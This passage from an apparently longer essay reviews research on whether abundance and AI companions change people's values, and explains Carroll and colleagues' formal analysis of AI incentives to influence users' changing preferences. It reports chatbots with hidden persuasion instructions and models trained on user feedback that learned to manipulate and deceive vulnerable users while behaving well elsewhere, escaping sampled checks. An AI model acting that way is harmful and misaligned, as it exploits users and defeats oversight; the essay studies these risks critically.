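A 1973 essay by Bernard Williams raises a further doubt about redesigned minds. It discusses Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has lived for 342 years and is bored with everything. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could interest her. If it changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she should look forward to that life now. This seems too pessimistic about gradual change. Most 20-year-olds are glad at the prospect of reaching 70, though they know their tastes will be different by then. The argument is stronger against someone who plans to replace their interests overnight.

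Bostrom also sets aside the question of who would own the machines. That is reasonable in a book about what would be worth wanting if everything went well, but it makes the book less useful to someone who receives an actual offer of abundance, because a person who depends on one supplier for food, housing and company cannot easily refuse whatever else the supplier wants to change.

### What happens to lottery winners

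Nobody has lived in Bostrom's world, but lottery winners do suddenly become rich. The best-known study of them, by Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, compared 22 winners of large American prizes with 22 of their neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness 4.0 and the neighbours 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking to a friend or eating breakfast. Many writers have since cited this as proof that money doesn't make people happier, but 22 winners is a small sample for such a broad claim.

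Better evidence comes from a 2020 study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so luck alone explained the difference in wealth. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Most winners kept working. In a related study, Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1 percent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 less a year.

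Winning the lottery also seems to change some political attitudes. In 2006, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green published a survey of 342 American winners. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and perhaps slightly more so to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of government were much the same. In Britain, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed the same people over several years and reported in 2014 that winners became more likely to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already got a fair share of the nation's wealth. Most of the British prizes were modest, so they are a poor guide to what a fortune would do. The American result looks partly like self-interest, since people with more to leave to their children have more reason to dislike an inheritance tax. The British winners' shift in what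 they consider fair is closer to a change of values.

On this evidence, people who become much richer are usually somewhat more satisfied and remain recognisably themselves. That is a reason to accept abundance when it leaves people free to pursue what they already care about. It doesn't support accepting a redesign of one's mind, because winning a lottery involves no such redesign.

Winning the lottery is a loose comparison even for abundance alone. Some of the winners' satisfaction may come from being richer than their neighbours, and that part would disappear if everyone won. Their money also buys the work of other people, who still need wages. A nurse who wins, resigns and finds her days empty can return to the hospital because patients still need her, but in Bostrom's world the hospital would have no use for her.

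## Do AI assistants and companions change what their users value?

Many people already turn to AI for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the past year, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8 percent who did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship.

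Teenagers may use companions more. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52 percent of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. But in a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), only 12 percent had used them for emotional or mental health support, so much of this use may be for fun.

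Most experiments have measured users' attitudes or attachments. A chatbot changes an attitude when it persuades someone to judge a colleague less harshly, and someone who misses an AI companion when it is unavailable has formed an attachment. Either could happen without a personal transformation, which would change the person's core values.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. They read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again.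 For four scenes, the chatbot discussed what had happened and had hidden instructions to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenes a third time.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though these figures come from only 26 people. Ratings of the scenes that participants hadn't discussed stayed close to 5.5 throughout.

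The chatbot's instructions make these results harder to interpret. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a participant is equally likely to rate the manager 5, 6 or 7, depending on her mood. Only her 6s and 7s count as high ratings, and they average 6.5. If she rates the manager again on another day, she will give 6 on average. That is a drop of half a point without any persuasion, the same as the drop in the real ratings straight after the lenient chats.

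The steady average for the undiscussed scenes doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because falls in high ratings could have cancelled out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues therefore analyzed these ratings separately according to whether they started above or below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas the ratings that the chatbot targeted did. This is good evidence that regression to the mean didn't cause the immediate effect.

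The two-week result is less secure. Over the fortnight, high ratings of undiscussed scenes also fell, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But regression to the mean should have lowered those ratings further, so some of the persuasion may have worn off without showing in the results. The most important comparison is whether the targeted high ratings fell further than the other high ratings over the full two weeks, and the researchers didn't report it. For the low ratings, the difference between targeted and undiscussed scenes over the fortnight wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have avoided this problem.

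The chatbot's arguments may not have caused the immediate effect either. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the manager in one condition and about pets in the other. Just thinking about the manager for longer might have softened an extreme rating.

The experiment mainly shows a change in attitude towards particular scenes, although the paper's title refers to moral values. Participants' views about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently, so the effect barely extended to a closely related judgement about the same people. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both kinds of chat equally convincing and liked the chatbots equally. However, someone could notice that a chatbot was arguing for leniency and still like it just as much.

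### A shift that faded by the next task

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied conversations with chatbots that, like most, had no secret instructions to change a user's moral views. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. In one, someone had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. A quarter of the participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. The others discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed these systems to help participants think, without recommending a choice or arguing for any value.

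Participants then wrote their advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values, as they had already done for a different dilemma without any AI. The questionnaire measured how much importance they gave to personal concerns, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and other people's welfare. On a six-point scale, the balance moved towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among those who had chatted than among those who had only read. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, and participants didn't report caring much less about other people.

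The researchers then gave everyone a third dilemma with no AI. By the end of it, the difference between the chatters and the readers had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08 points.

The experiment had a good comparison group, since everyone saw AI-written considerations and did the same tasks. But chatting took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time to think might have caused the shift. Every dilemma also set one person's interests against those of a partner or family. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three systems share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which would explain their similar effects, but the experiment didn't test this.

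The two experiments measured different things at the end, so comparing them doesn't show that deliberate persuasion lasts while undirected influence fades. Teng's participants rated the same eight scenes again, so they could have remembered an excuse for the manager without caring any less about fairness. Rahman's participants answered questions about their general priorities after a new dilemma, so a shift would have shown up only if it carried over to that dilemma. At the two-week follow-up, Teng and colleagues could have tested for a broader change by including scenes that participants had never discussed.

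A brief shift can still have lasting consequences if someone makes a large decision during it. Suppose a woman discusses a job offer abroad with a chatbot and accepts it during the conversation. Her priorities may return to normal within hours, but she is still going to emigrate. Rahman's participants were advising strangers, so nobody knows whether the effect would be as large for someone making her own decision.

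### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

To study repeated use, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 89 percent completed the study. The researchers made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B using a *steering vector*, a pattern added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity to make a trait stronger or weaker. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and expressed interest in building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or British policy.

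By the end, people who had used the warmer versions rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future an average of 5.83 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had used the colder ones. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised the average by 7.50 points. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation with the AI, and its warmth made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later.

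Attachment and the wish for future companionship both peaked with a version halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest one, which participants seem to have found excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become warmer. On a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version), the typical 2025 model scored 0.28, not far below the 0.5 at which the effects peaked.

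The researchers also measured *separation distress* by asking participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Distress averaged 6 points higher with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. It rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

Over the same period, the appeal of the warmer versions faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on. Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (being driven to seek it out). Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimated that there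 would be one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if those people also discussed personal matters.

These labels make the result sound more alarming than it is, because "wanting" here meant sadness when a conversation ended, which is far from addiction. The largest group, 45 percent of participants, came to both want and like the AI more. The warmer versions left people wanting more AI companionship, but after a month the researchers could detect no benefit to their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The random comparison was between warmer and colder AI, so it can't show whether either was better than no AI.

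Most of these findings concern attachment, though a stronger wish for AI companionship is also a changed preference. Organising one's life around a companion would be closer to a changed value, but four weeks of short conversations couldn't show whether people would do that. The warmer versions also made people more inclined to see the AI as a friend and to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. Believing that AI is conscious could change people's values in time, because anyone who thinks an AI can suffer has a reason to care how others treat it.

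### Longer studies of loneliness

Most research on whether people benefit from AI company is about loneliness, and the results are mixed. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it cites, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had also met briefly in person.

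Some people may benefit for longer. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that students in China with severe loneliness were less lonely after one, three and five months of using the companion app Replika. By contrast, a Stanford University study found lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). The study analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design and talk to characters. But unhappy people may be more likely to seek support in the first place.

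The same problem affects the best-known finding about heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people or emotional dependence. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, but they had chosen how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

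An experiment in which people stop using AI avoids this difficulty. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. The effects were small, and some participants may have made an extra effort to see friends because they knew what they had given up. But 84 percent used AI mainly for productivity, so it may reduce human contact even among people who don't treat it as a friend, for example by answering questions they would otherwise ask a colleague.

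Observational studies have run for longer. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. A two-year study led by Aalto University suggests that seeking emotional support from an AI companion can comfort people at first but draw them away from important human relationships, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

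Scores for loneliness and well-being are a poor guide to whether people's values have changed. Psychologists commonly understand loneliness as the gap between the company people want and the company they have. An AI companion could close that gap by helping a shy man make friends, or by making him stop wanting any. Either way, he would report being less lonely. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would also have to ask him how much he cared about having friends, before he started using the companion and afterwards.

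### Keeping a companion

Some people become attached to a chatbot that was not designed to win their affection. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 303 users of Replika or Character.AI how they saw their companions. Of these, 110 then talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. People who saw their own companion as more capable of thinking and acting for itself tended to feel closer to it.

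This suggests that people bring expectations from one AI relationship to the next, and that a few short conversations may be enough to revive them. Every participant already had a companion, so the result doesn't show how someone without one would respond. Only 84 people remained in the final week. Those who disliked the plain chatbot may have been more likely to leave, which could have produced some of the convergence.

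Stronger attachments became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people's companions ran on, with GPT-5. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. The forum's tone had been growing slightly more positive, but after the change it grew steadily more negative. One person described their companion as "lobotomized", and others felt that OpenAI was silencing theirs. A few preferred the new model, including one who found that their companion no longer flattered them mindlessly.

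Many of the participants worked hard to get their companions back. They kept documents describing the companion's personality and their history together, and some used these to recreate it on another company's system, which they called porting. They often came to think of the companion as a set of traits not tied to any particular product. For people who do all this, the relationship guides many of their choices and has become part of how they describe themselves. These are two of the signs that distinguish a value from a passing preference.

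None of the 13 people interviewed had intended to fall in love with an AI. Some had started by asking for help with job applications or creative writing. This fits Ullmann-Margalit's description of drifting. When interviewed, the participants had been in these relationships for ten months on average. One said it was the most healing relationship they had ever had. Another said that being with a companion had made them more sociable with humans.

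The clearest sign of personal transformation in Lee and colleagues' interviews is a participant who had left a religion and attributed this to the companion's influence. Losing a faith can change how a person spends their time, whom they see and how they judge their own past. But this is one person's account after the fact, and they may already have had doubts. About half of the interviewees had experienced trauma, so for some people a companion may have met an existing need without changing what they valued. Lee and colleagues also recruited mainly through communities devoted to AI companions, where they were unlikely to find people who had lost interest or regretted the experience.

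Attachment can also give people something new to care about. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post from about 2022 by a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but had begun to worry about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. The user found the thought so upsetting that they had avoided the companion for a day. Someone who had never used a companion might find that worry hard to understand. Knox and colleagues discuss such cases to suggest how companions might cause harm, and don't measure how common the cases are.

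### "It wasn't me"

The experiments provide little evidence of how often AI affects people's judgement in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. Claude is Anthropic's assistant, and two of the four researchers worked there. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model classified and summarised the conversations.

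The researchers call a value judgement *inauthentic* if it doesn't reflect the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide them across many situations. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person senses that the forest matters, but an AI subtly pressures them into accepting that economic needs should come first. The resulting judgement is inauthentic even though the person knows all the facts.

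Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's deepest values are, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for inauthentic judgements. They thought this potential arose when people handed moral questions over to Claude. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask Claude whether they were a good person, while in a severe one they might say they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their values. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

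In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Developers who train a model on such ratings could accidentally encourage the behaviour. But a high rating doesn't prove that anything went wrong. A woman who asks whether her partner's threats are abusive may be right to want a plain answer, even though the question is partly a moral one.

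In about 50 cases, users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or helped them word, often to partners, former partners or relatives. They later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Across the sample, about one conversation in 5,500 contained signs that someone had acted against their values in this way.

These words suggest that the senders' values had not changed, even though they sound like a description of a changed self. The senders regretted the messages because the messages violated values they still held. If Claude had changed those values, the senders would probably have recognised themselves in the messages when they reread them. The cases show that people can let an AI act for them in ways they dislike, which is a harm, but they don't show a personal transformation.

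Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of an inauthentic value judgement. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They did find people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, with Claude's encouragement. Most of them kept those beliefs, and these conversations received better ratings than average. Someone whose values had changed would have even less reason to complain.

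The definition is also hard to apply when a person's values change. Suppose that, after months of conversations, the person in the forest example sincerely comes to put economic growth first. Their judgement now reflects their own values, so it is authentic by the definition, unless the definition means the values they held before. Researchers would need a record of those earlier values to notice the change, and a transcript from a single week in December begins too late to provide one.

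## Whose preferences does an AI serve when it can change them?

Even with a full record of a person's earlier values, a designer wouldn't know which values an AI should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagined an AI that knows every outlook a person could come to have and how its own actions would bring each one about. What this AI should do depends on which outlook is used to judge the results. They compared eight ways of choosing, and each one either encourages influence that people may not want or rules out too much.

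### Rewards that can change

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function that scores each step. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the dirt in each room and the charge in the battery. The robot can clean or recharge, and it might earn a point for each clean room. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

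An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process has a reward function for each *cognitive state* the person might be in, and the AI's actions can affect which state comes next. A single step can therefore have several scores, because the person may judge it differently in their past, present and possible future cognitive states. Treating the cognitive state as part of the state of the world wouldn't remove the difficulty, since someone would still have to decide which cognitive state's reward function should score each step.

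A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, such as values, beliefs and moods, so the model covers more than personal transformation. Someone who refuses a second breakfast because they have just eaten could count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer to exclude such cases, but they doubt that existing methods of learning what people want can separate values from everything else.

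They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of how their reward function develops, compared with the inaction baseline, in which the AI always does nothing. A scoring rule creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under the rule influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an AI that changed people by accident while pursuing something else could still have such an incentive.

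### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Under each outlook, Bob scores the AI's actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
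| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he comes to believe it, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best by both outlooks, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

A designer might score each moment by Bob's outlook at that moment, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. If the AI influences Bob at every step, the first step scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and every later step scores 100.

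One step: inaction 10, influence −100

Two steps: inaction 20, influence −100 + 100 = 0

Three steps: inaction 30, influence −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Influence is the better policy for any horizon of three steps or more. It is 110 points behind inaction after the first step, but it gains 90 points relative to inaction at each later step. Over ten steps, it scores 800 points, compared with 100 for inaction.

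Bob could not rule out becoming a conspiracy theorist by giving it a lower score, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest. Even a score of −1,000 would only delay the result, because influencing him would still earn the higher total from the thirteenth step. Bob could make his objection grow with the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would go on outbidding each other. Real-time reward also adds one self's points to another's, so it needs the common scale that was hard to find for Clara and the nun.

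Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person wants neither before nor after being changed. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who at first scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but once influenced scores them 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person gives both options higher scores. The AI would earn more by changing the person, even though the person prefers inaction at every step.

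### Derek the poet

One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Under this *initial reward*, the best policy would be to leave Bob alone, because he would initially score inaction 10 and influence −100.

Judging the AI's actions by the person's initial preferences works badly for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and score it −10 at every step. Because he initially values being a poet above everything else, the best policy under this rule is to turn him into one and keep him writing however miserable he becomes. Any negative score would give the same result, since the rule doesn't count what Derek thinks once he is a poet.

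Derek's case also shows that an AI can have an incentive to change someone's outlook even if it gives no weight to the new outlook. The AI pursues what Derek initially wants, and achieving that happens to change what he wants.

Initial reward can also trap people in the outlook they started with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, the AI would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob about his preferences again every month might not help, because the AI would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would give the same answer.

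In a less dramatic case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

### Eight ways to keep score

The difference between the simplest rules is clearest in their formulas. Let *R*₀ be the person's reward function at the start, *R*₁ the one after one step, and so on up to *R*ₙ at the end. Let *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on be the AI's actions. If we leave out the state of the world, which never changes in Bob's case, the totals are:

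Real-time reward: *R*₀(*a*₀) + *R*₁(*a*₁) + … + *R*ₙ₋₁(*a*ₙ₋₁)

Initial reward: *R*₀(*a*₀) + *R*₀(*a*₁) + … + *R*₀(*a*ₙ₋₁)

Final reward: *R*ₙ(*a*₀) + *R*ₙ(*a*₁) + … + *R*ₙ(*a*ₙ₋₁)

The table gives the best policy for Bob and Derek under each of the eight rules, assuming Bob starts with his original outlook and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Rule | Whose outlook scores each step | Bob | Derek |
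|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at that step | Influence him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The self at the end | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | The self at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The self there would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | The self at that step, with all influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
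| Myopic | The self at that step, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

*Final reward* has some appeal because people often judge things better in retrospect, but it gives an AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Over a single step, the best policy is to influence Bob, since the resulting Bob scores it 100 and the original Bob's −100 isn't counted. For Derek, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last. He presumably then recovers his old ambition and approves, in retrospect, of years he hated.

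*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the outlooks the person would probably have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. It avoids lock-in for Charlie, who was going to question his habits anyway. It can't help someone who would never have questioned their habits, and it fails Derek because he would have kept wanting to be a poet without the AI.

*Constrained real-time reward* allows only policies under which the person's outlook develops exactly as it would have without the AI. Within that limit, the AI does whatever the person likes at the time. The limit rules out manipulation, but also any teaching or therapy that would change what someone cares about.

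*Myopic reward* counts only the next step. The AI leaves the original Bob alone, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him what he wants. *Privileged reward* uses one outlook throughout, so the designer must know which outlook is right. One such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Even if the designer chooses the right outlook, it may not last, because serving Derek's ambition removes that ambition.

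Another option would be Pettigrew's weighted average of the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, though the designer would need to choose the weights and put every self's preferences on a common scale.

*ParetoUD*, which is short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, avoids comparing scales. A policy passes the first part of the test only if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as inaction:

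Expected reward of the policy ≥ expected reward of inaction, for every possible self

The second part rejects a policy if another policy that passes the first part is better for some self and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues say that the first part generalises Pettigrew's proposed standard for nudges, which is that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial.

ParetoUD permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up with, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career and forbids it to do nothing.

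Agreement like this may be rare. Bob, with his original outlook, would veto any influence, so inaction is the only policy left. Selves who would exist only if the AI created them also get a veto. If an AI could turn Taylor into a hermit who thought all paid work shameful, the hermit could veto both careers. An AI that could change people in more ways would therefore often have fewer permissible ways to help them.

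### Looking further ahead

In Bob's case, influence became worthwhile only at the third step, so shortening the horizon might seem to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward becomes dangerous over long horizons in a class of cases. Their Theorem 1 covers situations with finitely many states and actions, no chance events, and two possible reward functions. The person starts with one reward function and can acquire the other, permanently, only if the AI takes a particular action. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

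The proof works because changing someone loses a fixed number of points, while the gain continues at every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds an extra half point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 2,000 steps and exceeds it from then on. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies to his case.

Short horizons also cause problems, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system optimized only one step ahead will use the headline because its objective leaves out the lost trust. A longer horizon includes that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But if the end of the interaction is known in advance, the system's best policy is to serve honest news until the final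 step and then use clickbait, because losing trust can no longer reduce later clicks.

Lengthening the planning horizon can also give a system time to discover slower kinds of influence. A recommender that stops using clickbait because it now plans over months might find that it can make people addicted. In one artificial example, influence scores higher than inaction only over horizons of medium length. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7, falling by 1 each step.

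| Horizon | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

A designer would find that this system has an incentive to influence people when tested over ten steps, but not over five or twenty.

It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. A recommender that picks one video at a time seems myopic, even if its designers score each pick by how long the viewer's whole session lasts and keep retraining the system on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions become accurate enough, such a system will eventually choose videos as though it were planning the entire session.

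### What training methods reward

Designers rarely choose one of the eight rules explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that they choose one implicitly when they choose a training method. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period are closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. When the paper appeared, most deployed recommenders optimised only the next choice, which is closer to myopic reward. Developers who first learn what a person wants and then train an AI to pursue it over long simulated conversations are using something like initial reward.

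Chatbots are harder to classify, partly because the answer depends on how a researcher divides the conversation into steps. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce replies like the ones those people prefer. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If each whole reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward.

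The comparison also makes the simplifying assumptions that the system can infer the rater's outlook from the information it has, that different people's outlooks change in the same way, and that the training covers every outlook users might start with. None of these is likely to be fully true. If they fail, the system learns a blend of many people's judgements at different times, and the privileged self it serves does not correspond to any actual person. The raters are also often not the users. An AI trained on the judgements of paid raters has a direct incentive to influence them, which may or may not lead it to influence users in the same way.

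Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function, whereas a real system has to estimate them from inconsistent answers. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) reports that people's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney shifted over time. Someone's later answers may differ because they are more carefully considered, or because the person has not yet formed a stable view. An AI would need to distinguish these cases before deciding which self to serve.

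There is some evidence that rewarding a model for users' approval can lead it to manipulate them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

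Meta has trained a chatbot partly on real users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version that gave them the most weight received 28 percent more hearts, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7 percent more. The chatbot's tone became noticeably bubblier, and optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the weight on hearts rose.

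Because Han and colleagues rewarded each reply separately, their method is closest to myopic reward. But they chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, so the reward is also connected to longer-term use. Both experiments show that models learn to win approval in ways their developers didn't intend. Neither measured whether anyone's values changed, and an AI could win approval for years without turning anyone into a Bob.

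Personalised systems may have more opportunity to change their users' preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of possible *preference laundering*, in which a system gradually moves users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper does not estimate how often this happens.

### The same numbers, a different story

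Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. A nudge would energise her, and she would then score being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Once energised, she would even want the AI to nudge her at times when she was tired and didn't want it to.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions have the same effects on the two people's outlooks. Any rule that uses only the numbers must therefore let the AI both convert Bob to conspiracy theories and get Diana to be more active, or do neither. Many readers will want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a situation may not be enough to identify the right policy, even if there is one.

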